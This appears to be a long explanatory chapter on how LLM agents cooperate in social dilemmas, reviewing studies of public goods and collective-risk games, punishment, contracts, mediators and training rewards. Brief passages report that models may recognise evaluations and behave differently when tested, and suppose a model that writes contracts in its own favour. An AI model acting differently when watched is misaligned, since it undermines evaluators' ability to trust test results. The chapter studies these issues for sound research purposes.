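Willis and colleagues checked the strategies by hand for safety before using them in their 2025 study of pairs. Reading an agent's code can reveal an explicit rule, such as defecting in the last round, or a mismatch between the model's written plan and its code. Reading code is much less useful for predicting how hundreds of sensible-looking programs will behave together, and it isn't possible when a language model chooses each move afresh instead of writing a program.

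A more systematic check is to record a program's response to every possible history, as Willis and colleagues did in their 2026 study of groups. With four players and seven rounds, a program can face one history before round one, four before round two, 16 before round three and so on, for a total of 5,461. They ran each program 30 times per history because some programs make random choices.

This covers situations that might never come up in ordinary testing. It also showed that, in the common-pool game, programs written under the instruction to be "collective" didn't group with those written under its synonyms "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

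Testing a program on every possible history can still give a misleading average. Three-quarters of the 5,461 histories lead into round seven, the last round, so the average mostly reflects how the program plays that round. Gemini's Selfish programs contributed far more than the other models' in every round except the last, yet all three models looked similar on the main summary measure. The method also can't scale to large groups. With 64 players and 20 rounds, a program could face about 2 × 10³⁴ histories going into the last round alone.

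### Self-play, scripted partners and mixed groups

Self-play, which uses the same model for every player, takes few resources and can expose serious failures, including some that a general capability score would not show. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten identical agents on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping. Across eight models, the number of tasks a group completed was unrelated to the model's general capability.

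Good results in self-play are much weaker evidence. Two Always Cooperates earn 20 coins each in ten rounds of Case's game, and so do two Copycats. Against Always Cheat, Always Cooperate ends on −10 and Copycat on −1. Self-play can't distinguish the two strategies, however many games are played, because neither ever faces a cheater. *SODE* (2026) reports that this matters for language models, because models trained to follow instructions often cooperated in a passive way that a partner could exploit, while reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains that made cooperation unstable.

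Developers can use scripted partners to create the missing situations. Because a script's behaviour is known, a developer can calculate the best reply and compare the model's play with it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested models against 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of them. When a partner changed strategy partway through, the models responded within a few rounds. But real partners may do things no one thought to script, and may react to the agent in ways a script doesn't.

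The prompt can also affect the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes repeating the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma with different personas, descriptions of the game and ways of presenting past moves. The design includes both self-play and games against four scripted partners, so researchers can check whether a change in wording affects one kind of test more than the other.

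Testing mixed groups, which contain different models, can reveal failures that depend on the combination, but there are many combinations to test. If models can repeat, five models can form 205 different mixed groups of six players, even ignoring who sits where, and a new model adds many more.

### Five models facing a shared disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a six-player game, using self-play, scripted partners and mixed groups. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. After each round, everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

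An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk p is below one-half, and exactly 120 when it is above one-half. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at any risk below certainty, since one player can't reach 120 alone.

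The researchers ran 3,950 games: 550 in self-play at eleven levels of risk, 900 with changes to the prompt or settings, 1,000 with scripted partners and 1,500 with two models in the same group. The table shows the self-play games. Its last column compares the models' expected payoffs with the best a group could have achieved.

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost |
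|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four models contributed even when there was no risk, although this cost them money and helped nobody. All except Grok also contributed almost the same amount at every positive level of risk. The contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence of habit, because caution can't explain giving up 20 units when there is nothing to insure against. Caution could explain the steady contributions at positive risk, since a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40.

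Success rates don't show how differently the models behaved. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok's groups usually reached it around round seven and then kept contributing, giving up about 13 more units per player. Qwen contributed 2 a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth. All of its groups would have reached the target if their members had repeated their previous move.

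The original prompt never stated the player's goal, and it said that the group "must" reach the target, so the models might have treated contributing as an instruction. Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, but when the prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution fell to 0.3 units, Gemini's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, while Grok's stayed at 36.7. Much of the apparent waste therefore came from an unclear goal. But even with the goal stated, only GPT contributed little at 10 per cent risk and a full share at 90 per cent.

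When asked in separate calls which choice had the higher payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. A developer who only questioned the models would have overestimated how well they would respond to incentives.

### What the scripted partners revealed

If a player's five partners always contribute nothing, the player can't reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the player's help. The best reply in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did so. The models played 186 of the 1,000 scripted games perfectly, and in all 186 the best reply was contributing an equal share.

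Some early contributions are reasonable, since a player doesn't yet know what its partners will do. Contributions in later rounds, when nothing can change the outcome any more, are the clearest evidence of waste. In those rounds GPT contributed nothing, and Claude and Gemini almost nothing. Qwen still gave an average of 12.1 units when its partners never contributed, and Grok gave 16.2 when its partners always gave 4. Arithmetic mistakes may explain part of this waste, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the total.

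The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while risk accounted for at most 5 per cent. The models adapted to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most.

Self-play did not show how the models would respond to different partners. In 99.7 per cent of its self-play seats, Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in every round, which fits both a player who always contributes its share and one who contributes only if others do. Beside five partners who contributed nothing, Gemini kept contributing until the group could no longer reach the target, so it was responding to whether the group could still succeed rather than to whether the others contributed. GPT made equal contributions in self-play but gave only 4.5 units beside five very generous partners,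 which showed that it was willing to free-ride.

### One different player

When a Qwen player replaced one of six Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini players together contribute 100 units, and a Qwen player who skips the last round adds 18, so the pool ends 2 units short. Gemini's exact contributions were ideal in self-play but left no margin for a player who contributed less.

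Five Claude players with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games because Claude tends to contribute slightly more than its share, which looks wasteful in self-play. One Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to reach the target in 25 of 30 games, though this considerably reduced Grok's own payoff. Generosity also reduced what others gave. GPT contributed 10.5 units when playing with five Grok players, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1.

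Huynh and colleagues then used these payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. Within a group, whoever contributes less always earns more on average, unless disaster is certain to follow a missed target. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection therefore favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its groupmates. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time under selection, compared with 76 per cent if someone had picked a model at random.

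In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. The payoffs of a single Qwen newcomer at 90 per cent risk show why:

- In a population of six, the newcomer averages 9.5 units and the five Gemini players 9.2. Qwen has harmed itself, but has harmed the others slightly more.
- In a population of 30, the newcomer still averages 9.5. Most Gemini players are now in groups without it and earn 20, so Gemini's overall average is 18.1.

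The change happened at a population of only seven or eight. Here the population grew while the groups stayed the same size, so this doesn't conflict with the finding that cooperation did worse in groups of 64. At 10 per cent risk, where reaching the target isn't worth the cost, Qwen won in both populations.

Selection was strong in these calculations. If another agent earned 5 units more, an agent would copy it more than 99 per cent of the time. Under much weaker selection, GPT narrowly led in the population of six at the two higher risks. The results also depend on the prompt. Qwen's average contribution in self-play rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units when the researchers removed the original prompt's hints about equal shares. All five models are ones a company might run in large numbers, not the most capable available, so the experiment provides little evidence about how stronger models would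 play.

### The case against more toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to teach us much about advanced agents. The games are far simpler than real situations, and small changes in wording can alter how models play. Current models may also cooperate because they aren't good at pursuing goals, which could make them look safer than their successors will be. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

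Tilli proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, such as whether others can exploit them, whether they keep commitments and whether they want to do better than others. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects groups. This should make it easier to tell whether an agent is cooperative or merely confused. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

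The best evidence that agents' play in games predicts their performance in other teamwork comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Play in the games predicted the quality of the reports even after the researchers controlled for model size and three capability benchmarks. In one game, players drew on a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that took more from the pool produced less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports.

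The other games gave less consistent results. Models that put in more effort when the group's payoff depended on the member who tried least wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. Models that took more from a common resource wrote reports that were less accurate but higher in quality. So a buyer couldn't simply choose the most cooperative model.

The results may also be less certain than they appear, because the regression covers 3,473 test conditions but only 41 models and has no separate term for each model's peculiarities. Its margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues claim a predictive association, not a causal one. Their closest test of causation was a prompt telling agents to consider what others were thinking. The prompt improved play in the games and made the reports more complete, but not more accurate or better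 written. Each team also consisted of copies of one model working towards a shared goal, unlike agents working for competing users.

Rankings based on such games can also be unstable. *SocialGym* (2026) ranked ten models on 22 social games and measured how closely the rankings from two random halves of the data agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, economic games scored 0.68 and social-strategy games 0.55, while the other types scored 0.89 or more.

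Tilli's argument is convincing against experiments that report only how often a model cooperates. It is weaker against experiments like those of Huynh and colleagues, which use a simple game to measure particular properties, such as whether a model responds to incentives or keeps cooperating when others free-ride. Tilli also accepts that simulations can test predictions about how agents with known properties will behave together.

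### Familiar games and recognised tests

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so it is almost certainly in models' training data. When a model defects in a single round, as all six did in CoopEval, it may have worked out the answer or reproduced it from that data. Renaming the moves, as Tonini and Galke did with "action a" and "action b", helps a little, but a model could still recognise the payoffs.

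Models may also behave differently because they know they're being tested, and this problem may be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. That finding comes from general safety testing, not from social dilemmas, so we can't infer from it whether the model would cooperate more or less in a game it recognised.

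Many game experiments make it easy for agents to recognize that they are in an experiment. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt describes "a group experiment that simulates a collective-risk social dilemma", and their neutral version still refers to a group experiment. The prompt in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes the model's neighbours as human and shows the screen used in the experiment.

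Developers could instead build the same payoffs into an ordinary task, such as sharing access to a server, and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in the labelled game. Any difference could arise because the model recognised the labelled game or because the setting changed, and even if it behaved the same in both, it might have recognised both as tests.

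## Changing the payoffs with punishment, contracts and mediators

Developers can test how an agent responds to incentives, and whoever runs the game can also change those incentives by letting players fine each other, sign binding agreements or have a third party choose their moves. These methods don't require the agents to care about anyone else's payoff.

### Punishing one player

In a large group, withholding a contribution is a poor way to retaliate because it hurts everyone. In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in public goods experiments target individuals instead. Players saw what each group member had contributed and could then pay to reduce particular members' earnings. Contributions usually decline in such games, but they rose when punishment was available, and groups that stayed together came close to contributing everything. In a follow-up published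 in 2002, people still paid to punish even though they never met the same person twice, so only strangers would benefit if the target behaved better afterwards.

Suppose the public goods game has a multiplier of 2, and each point spent on punishment takes three points from the target. In a group of 64, a defector gains 0.97 points, and one member can cancel that gain by spending 0.32 points. Without punishment, 31 members would have to stop contributing to cancel it. But the punisher has to know who defected.

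Spending 0.32 points on punishment is also a poor investment for the punisher. If the defector starts contributing, every member gains 0.03 points a round, so the punisher needs 11 rounds to recover the points spent. Everyone else gains just as much without spending any. In a group of four, the punisher spends 0.17 points and gains 0.5 in the next round, but each member would still prefer that someone else punish. Punishing is therefore a public good too, and researchers call those who contribute but never punish second-order free-riders.

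Selection does little to remove these free-riders once everybody contributes. There is then nobody to punish, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same, and their shares of the population drift at random. If punishers become too rare, defectors can return, much as they do when unconditional cooperators drift into a population of tit-for-tat players.

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), Karl Sigmund and colleagues modelled a remedy for second-order free-riding, where players contribute to the public good but leave punishment to others. Players can pay into a punishment fund before the public goods game starts. Those who haven't paid are visible even if everyone contributes to the public good, so the fund can punish them too. The fund did better than punishment by individuals when it punished second-order free-riders, but worse when it punished only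 those who failed to contribute to the public good.

Members contribute to a punishment fund even when there is no one to punish. If each of 64 members contributes 0.05 points a round, the fund can use the resulting 3.2 points to take away 9.6 from defectors, enough to cancel the gains of nine of them. In a group without defectors, each member still earns 1.95 points instead of 2. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

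People may also punish cooperators. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some societies often punished those who had contributed more than themselves. Such punishment removes much of the incentive to contribute.

### Language models with the power to punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, language model agents generally made the same mistake of punishing high contributors more, although the model with 32 billion parameters targeted low contributors. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, since the punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next.

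*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a design close to Fehr and Gächter's. Each group consisted of four copies of the same open-weight model. Each copy received 20 points a round for ten rounds, and each punishment point took three points from its target. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with usable results, in one case by about half the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

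These agents needed punishment less than people do. Without it, only one of 11 models contributed less at the end than at the start, and several were already contributing nearly everything, so punishment could do little to help. The losses from punishment were also large. Agents typically spent 2.5 points a round on it, which destroyed another 7.5, for a total loss of 10 points per agent. Full cooperation in this game gives each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation.

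Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents avoid sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven copies of a model chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that allowed neither. Rewarding another agent cost one token and gave the recipient one, while punishing cost one and took three from the target.

Four models without special training in reasoning contributed an average of 14 to 19 of their 20 tokens, and three of the four almost always chose the group with sanctions. The reasoning models averaged between 5 and 13. One of them, o1-mini, chose the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. Two of the reasoning models' results come from a single run each. In CoopEval, newer models defected in single rounds with or without reasoning, so the division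 between reasoning and other models seems dated.

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people in the original human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. GPT-4o cooperated well and essentially never punished. Its agents therefore can't have learned from experience that free-riding leads to punishment, and we can't tell from the experiment how they would have responded to a persistent free-rider. Agents can apparently follow a punishment rule when given one. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes simulations of friends sharing a restaurant bill in which agents accurately applied assigned strategies such as punishing defectors.

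### Contracts

A contract here makes payments between the players depend on what they do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 3 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

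Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, even in a single round. The contract doesn't change the total points in each cell. Any payment above 2 would work, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator.

Contracts also work well despite errors. Suppose the enforcer misreads each move with probability ε. Defecting then raises a player's chance of having to pay by only 1 − 2ε, so the payment must exceed 2 ÷ (1 − 2ε) points to deter defection. That is 2.22 points at a 5 per cent error rate and 3.33 at 20 per cent. Cooperators sometimes pay by mistake, but they receive mistaken payments equally often, and an error doesn't set off a round of retaliation.

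The players still have to agree to the contract. If it takes effect only when both accept it, both get 3 points if they accept and 1 if either refuses. Tewolde and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work showing that players don't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each commits to payments separately.

Agents may have to write the contract themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-player board game. Crossing a red square uses up a red chip, and crossing a blue square uses up a blue one. Each player starts with two green chips, for the start and the goal, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. On some boards, neither player can reach the goal alone. They can promise to supply the chips for each other's moves, but whoever gets help first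 can then break the promise.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract. In the first, the players' agreement becomes a list of squares, and the game automatically takes a chip from whoever promised to pay. A player who has run out of chips scores zero. In the second, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model reads the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covers that move. The third moves points between players who reach the goal. Contracts could improve on ordinary trading. They were particularly relevant on boards where only one player needed help, because without them the agents did poorly there and the stronger player had little reason to cooperate.

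### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan in advance and then moves for any player who delegates to it. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose the plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows the row player's points.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
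| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if the other player also delegates. Tit-for-tat also cooperates conditionally, but it has to risk cooperating first to find out how its partner will respond. The mediator's move depends on who has delegated, so a defector can't exploit it even once.

Delegation removes the tipping point that Copycats face in *The Evolution of Trust*. In a large population where a share x delegates and the rest defect, delegators average 1 + 2x points and defectors average 1. Delegators earn more however rare they are, so always-defect is not evolutionarily stable here, even though mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

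### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation, using the same models and games. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

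They used four dilemmas:

- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- A public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but whoever named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 less. Equal prices carry no adjustment. Each player wants to undercut the other by one, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.
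- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money and a partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.

In repeated play, the models kept the same partners, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, which is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in all four games. In the reputation setting, partners changed every round. One version showed a partner's recent history, and the other also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and all the participants voted on the proposals. Each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

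The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
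| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about four out of five decisions.

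Repetition worked less than half as well in the three-player public goods game as in the prisoner's dilemma, although grim trigger can sustain cooperation in either game with a continuation probability of only one-half. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game, and retaliation in a group of three also hurts the remaining cooperator. Contracts did slightly better in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In 94 per cent of cases, the proposed contract made contributing at least as good for a player as withholding, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse, partly because some models proposed flawed mediators and partly because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't reliably delegate.

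Average payoffs can also obscure losses by individual agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation, so contract payments must have moved points from Claude to Qwen. Claude's margin of error is large, but a user whose agent signs a bad contract could end up worse off than if no one had cooperated.

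### Why reputation came last

Reputation did poorly even though it can sustain cooperation in theory. Models defected at least 80 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, so a model that punished a defector could get a bad record for doing so, as under image scoring. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Adding the histories of earlier partners should have helped models recognise justified defections, but it made the results worse. Models cooperated more when histories were shorter and when another round was less likely, although the latter should discourage cooperation.

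Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, while players have to interpret a history. Consistent with this, 58 per cent of the models' explanations under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The models also had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents did much better with written messages, but each population consisted of copies of one model.

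Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of these mechanisms, so other versions could rank differently. The ranking also depends on the game. In CoopEval's stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, the two kinds of reputation scored highest, with 4.96 and 4.89 points out of 5, and contracts scored lowest of the five mechanisms, with 4.33.

### What selection did

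Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to higher-earning models. All six models started with equal shares. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost points whenever it cooperated with a defector, so selection removed it and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate earned less. In the repeated public goods game, for example, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned at least 1.49 points out of a possible 1.5 against the population that selection eventually produced, while GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen earned between 1.24 and 1.31. If half of a mixed population cooperates reliably, only one in eight random groups of three consists entirely of reliable cooperators. As the other models disappeared, nearly every group became cooperative, so a score of 0.33 could rise to 0.99. The researchers didn't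 run the selection calculation for reputation, because partners kept changing and there was no fixed payoff for one model against another.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a contest between six existing models that no new model can enter. A new model, such as one that had learned to write contracts in its own favour, could undo the cooperation, as new strategies did in García and van Veelen's simulations.

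The starting mix also matters, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, as it does with repetition and reputation. A player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate or to accept a contract that needs everyone's agreement. Starting with equal shares of six models, several of them willing to cooperate, favours cooperation.

### Would this rescue a group of 64?

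Selection produced nearly full cooperation in CoopEval and nearly none in the public goods game with groups of 64 described earlier. The results are compatible because the games differed. CoopEval's largest group had three players, and each got back half of what it contributed, compared with about 3 per cent in the group of 64. The players in the large groups were also anonymous and could not make agreements. No experiment described here gave contracts or mediators to groups that large.

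A contract can remove the incentive to defect by taking 1 point from each defector and sharing it among the other members. This is enough in a group of any size, because a defector never gains more than the unit it keeps. Getting everyone to sign is harder. One refusal stops a contract that needs unanimous agreement, and those who refuse can free-ride if the contract binds only its signers.

The same choice arises with mediators. If a mediator contributes for its users only when the whole group delegates, delegators never earn less than defectors, but they earn more only when all 63 of their groupmates delegate. As with strict conditional cooperators, such groups are so rare that even if 90 per cent of the population delegates, the average advantage is only 0.0013 points, and selection for delegating is very weak. If the mediator instead contributed with only 33 delegators, each of them would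 earn 1.03 points, slightly more than if everyone defected, while the 31 outsiders would each earn 2.03.

The operator of a shared service can get around this by making the contract a condition of access. It could charge any AI assistant that sends too many requests and divide the money among the others. The assistants could stay anonymous to each other, since only the operator would need to know which account sent each request.

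### Elected leaders

A group can also choose a leader to coordinate it without giving the leader power over payoffs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of eight or 20 agents that harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. Before each harvest, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one of them. Everyone then harvested privately. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken. The leader reported on this and opened a discussion, but couldn't stop anyone from taking too much.

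Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted more than twice as long. The table shows GPT-4o's results in groups of eight told to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
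| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

The leader's personality, which the researchers assigned in the prompt, mattered more than the election. A permanent prosocial leader, who tried to maximise the group's harvest, was better than an elected one, but a permanent competitive leader was worse than having no leader. Elections helped mainly by keeping competitive candidates out of office, since agents usually voted for prosocial or altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

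Leadership also helped in the larger groups. Without a leader, 20 GPT-4.1 agents exhausted the resource in the first cycle of every run. With elected leaders, they lasted an average of 5.6 cycles.

Some of these gains may have other causes. In groups with elected leaders, four of the eight agents were candidates with assigned personalities who also harvested, whereas the leaderless groups had only ordinary members. Some candidates took less than their share, which helped the resource survive whether or not anyone followed them. Groups with elected leaders also divided the harvest less equally than groups with a fixed prosocial leader.

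### What each device takes for granted

| Device | What someone must observe | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner's past moves | A good chance of another round |
| Reputation | Moves towards other partners | Lasting identities and a good chance of playing again |
| Individual punishment | Who failed to contribute | Members willing to pay for it |
| Contract | What each signatory did | Enforcement and transferable payoffs |
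| Mediator | Who delegated | A third party that can make the moves and keeps to its plan |

A mediator needs the least information because it only has to see which players have delegated to it. But those players have to give up control of their moves. In CoopEval, the experiment's software carried out the mediator's plan and collected the contract payments, so agents could count on both.

The assumption that payoffs are transferable is stronger than it looks. Players can easily transfer points and money, but if a user needs an answer within a second, a payment makes up for a delay only if it is worth as much to that user as the lost time.

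Enforcers can also have their own interests or make poor judgments. In *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), one agent in each group could fine the others, and biased or excessive fines reduced the group's earnings.

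## Training rewards, and cooperation that harms outsiders

Contracts and fines change the players' payoffs in a game. A developer can instead keep the game the same and change the reward an agent learns from, for example by adding other players' payoffs to it. How well the agent does against others still depends on the game's payoffs, so an agent that learned to cooperate may lose to one that learned only from its own payoffs.

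### Why independent learners defect

In independent learning, each agent adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that these agents usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if they start from random strategies.

A single learning step shows why. Suppose two agents play one round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. The first agent's expected payoff is

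V₁ = 1 + 4q − p − pq

The slope of this payoff with respect to p is −1 − q, which is negative whatever the partner does. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the slope is −1.5, and with a step size of 0.1 each agent lowers its probability to 0.35. This would raise an agent's payoff from 2.25 to 2.48 if its partner stayed at 0.5, but because both agents change, each gets 1.93. The slope is still negative, so both keep lowering their probabilities until they always defect.

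Repetition helps only if the partner already reciprocates strongly. Let r be the partner's responsiveness, meaning its chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates minus its chance after the agent defects. In a long match where both cooperate half the time, the slope becomes −1.5 + 3.5r, so cooperating more raises the agent's reward only if r is above 0.43. Random strategies have an average r of zero, so both agents tend to learn defection before either has a reason to cooperate.

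### Rewards that count other players

If the reward is the sum of both payoffs, the slope in the one-round game becomes 3 − 2q. This is always positive, so both agents learn to cooperate.

Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Against a defector, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting when w is above 1/4, but against a cooperator it does so only when w is above 2/3. When w is 1/2, each agent therefore does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's move. Any small difference between them then grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects.

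In a public goods game with n players and multiplier k, an agent learns to contribute if the weight on every other member's payoff is above (n − k) ÷ (k × (n − 1)). The same formula gave the amount of sorting that cooperators need. With a multiplier of 2, the weight must exceed 0.33 in groups of four and 0.49 in groups of 64.

Large groups therefore need only a somewhat higher weight, but they make learning harder. One contribution raises the group's total by 1 point. If the other 63 members each contribute half the time, their choices typically move the total by about 4 points, so an agent needs about 21 times as many games as in a group of four to detect its own effect on the total. An agent can learn much more easily from its own payoff, which contributing lowers by 0.97 points and the others' choices typically move by only 0.12.

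Training on summed payoffs also assumes that every player has the same reward. A selfish partner can exploit the agent by defecting while it cooperates. The partner gets 5 points and the agent gets 0, but the agent's reward is the sum, 5, compared with 2 if it had defected too. Its training therefore gives it no reason to stop cooperating.

### Inequity aversion

An inequity-averse agent loses some reward whenever players earn different amounts. In a version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, the two-player reward is

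own payoff − α × (partner's lead) − β × (own lead)

A lead is zero for a player who isn't ahead. People often call α envy and β guilt.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead, so a β above 0.4 makes cooperating better. Against a defector, defecting is still better, so the agent avoids the exploitation that summed rewards allow. But two inequity-averse agents can still learn to defect. If β is 0.6 and α is zero, cooperating is better only when the partner cooperates more than half the time. If α is also 0.6, the partner must cooperate more than 80 per cent of the time.

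Guilt works less well in large groups. Under the standard group version of the formula, when everyone else contributes to a public good with a multiplier of 2, an agent will contribute only if its β is above 0.5 in a group of four, or above 0.97 in a group of 64. The agent also has to know what everyone earns, so a selfish player could hide some of its earnings and appear to be behind.

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues applied inequity aversion to reinforcement learners in games that unfold over time, and found that it improved cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes this work in its course unit *Cooperative Agents*, and asks students why companies would avoid such training unless they faced outside pressure. It suggests one partial answer: most people would prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first.

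### Paying a partner to cooperate

Agents can also learn to reward each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2020 method for this called Learning to Incentivize Others. Each agent learns which of its partner's actions to reward by estimating how the reward will change what the partner learns.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 2.1 points for cooperating makes cooperation the partner's best move. If both agents pay, the payments cancel out and each earns 3 points. But a selfish partner could accept the payment and offer none in return. If both still cooperated, the selfish partner would earn 5.1 points and the payer 0.9, less than the payer would get from mutual defection.

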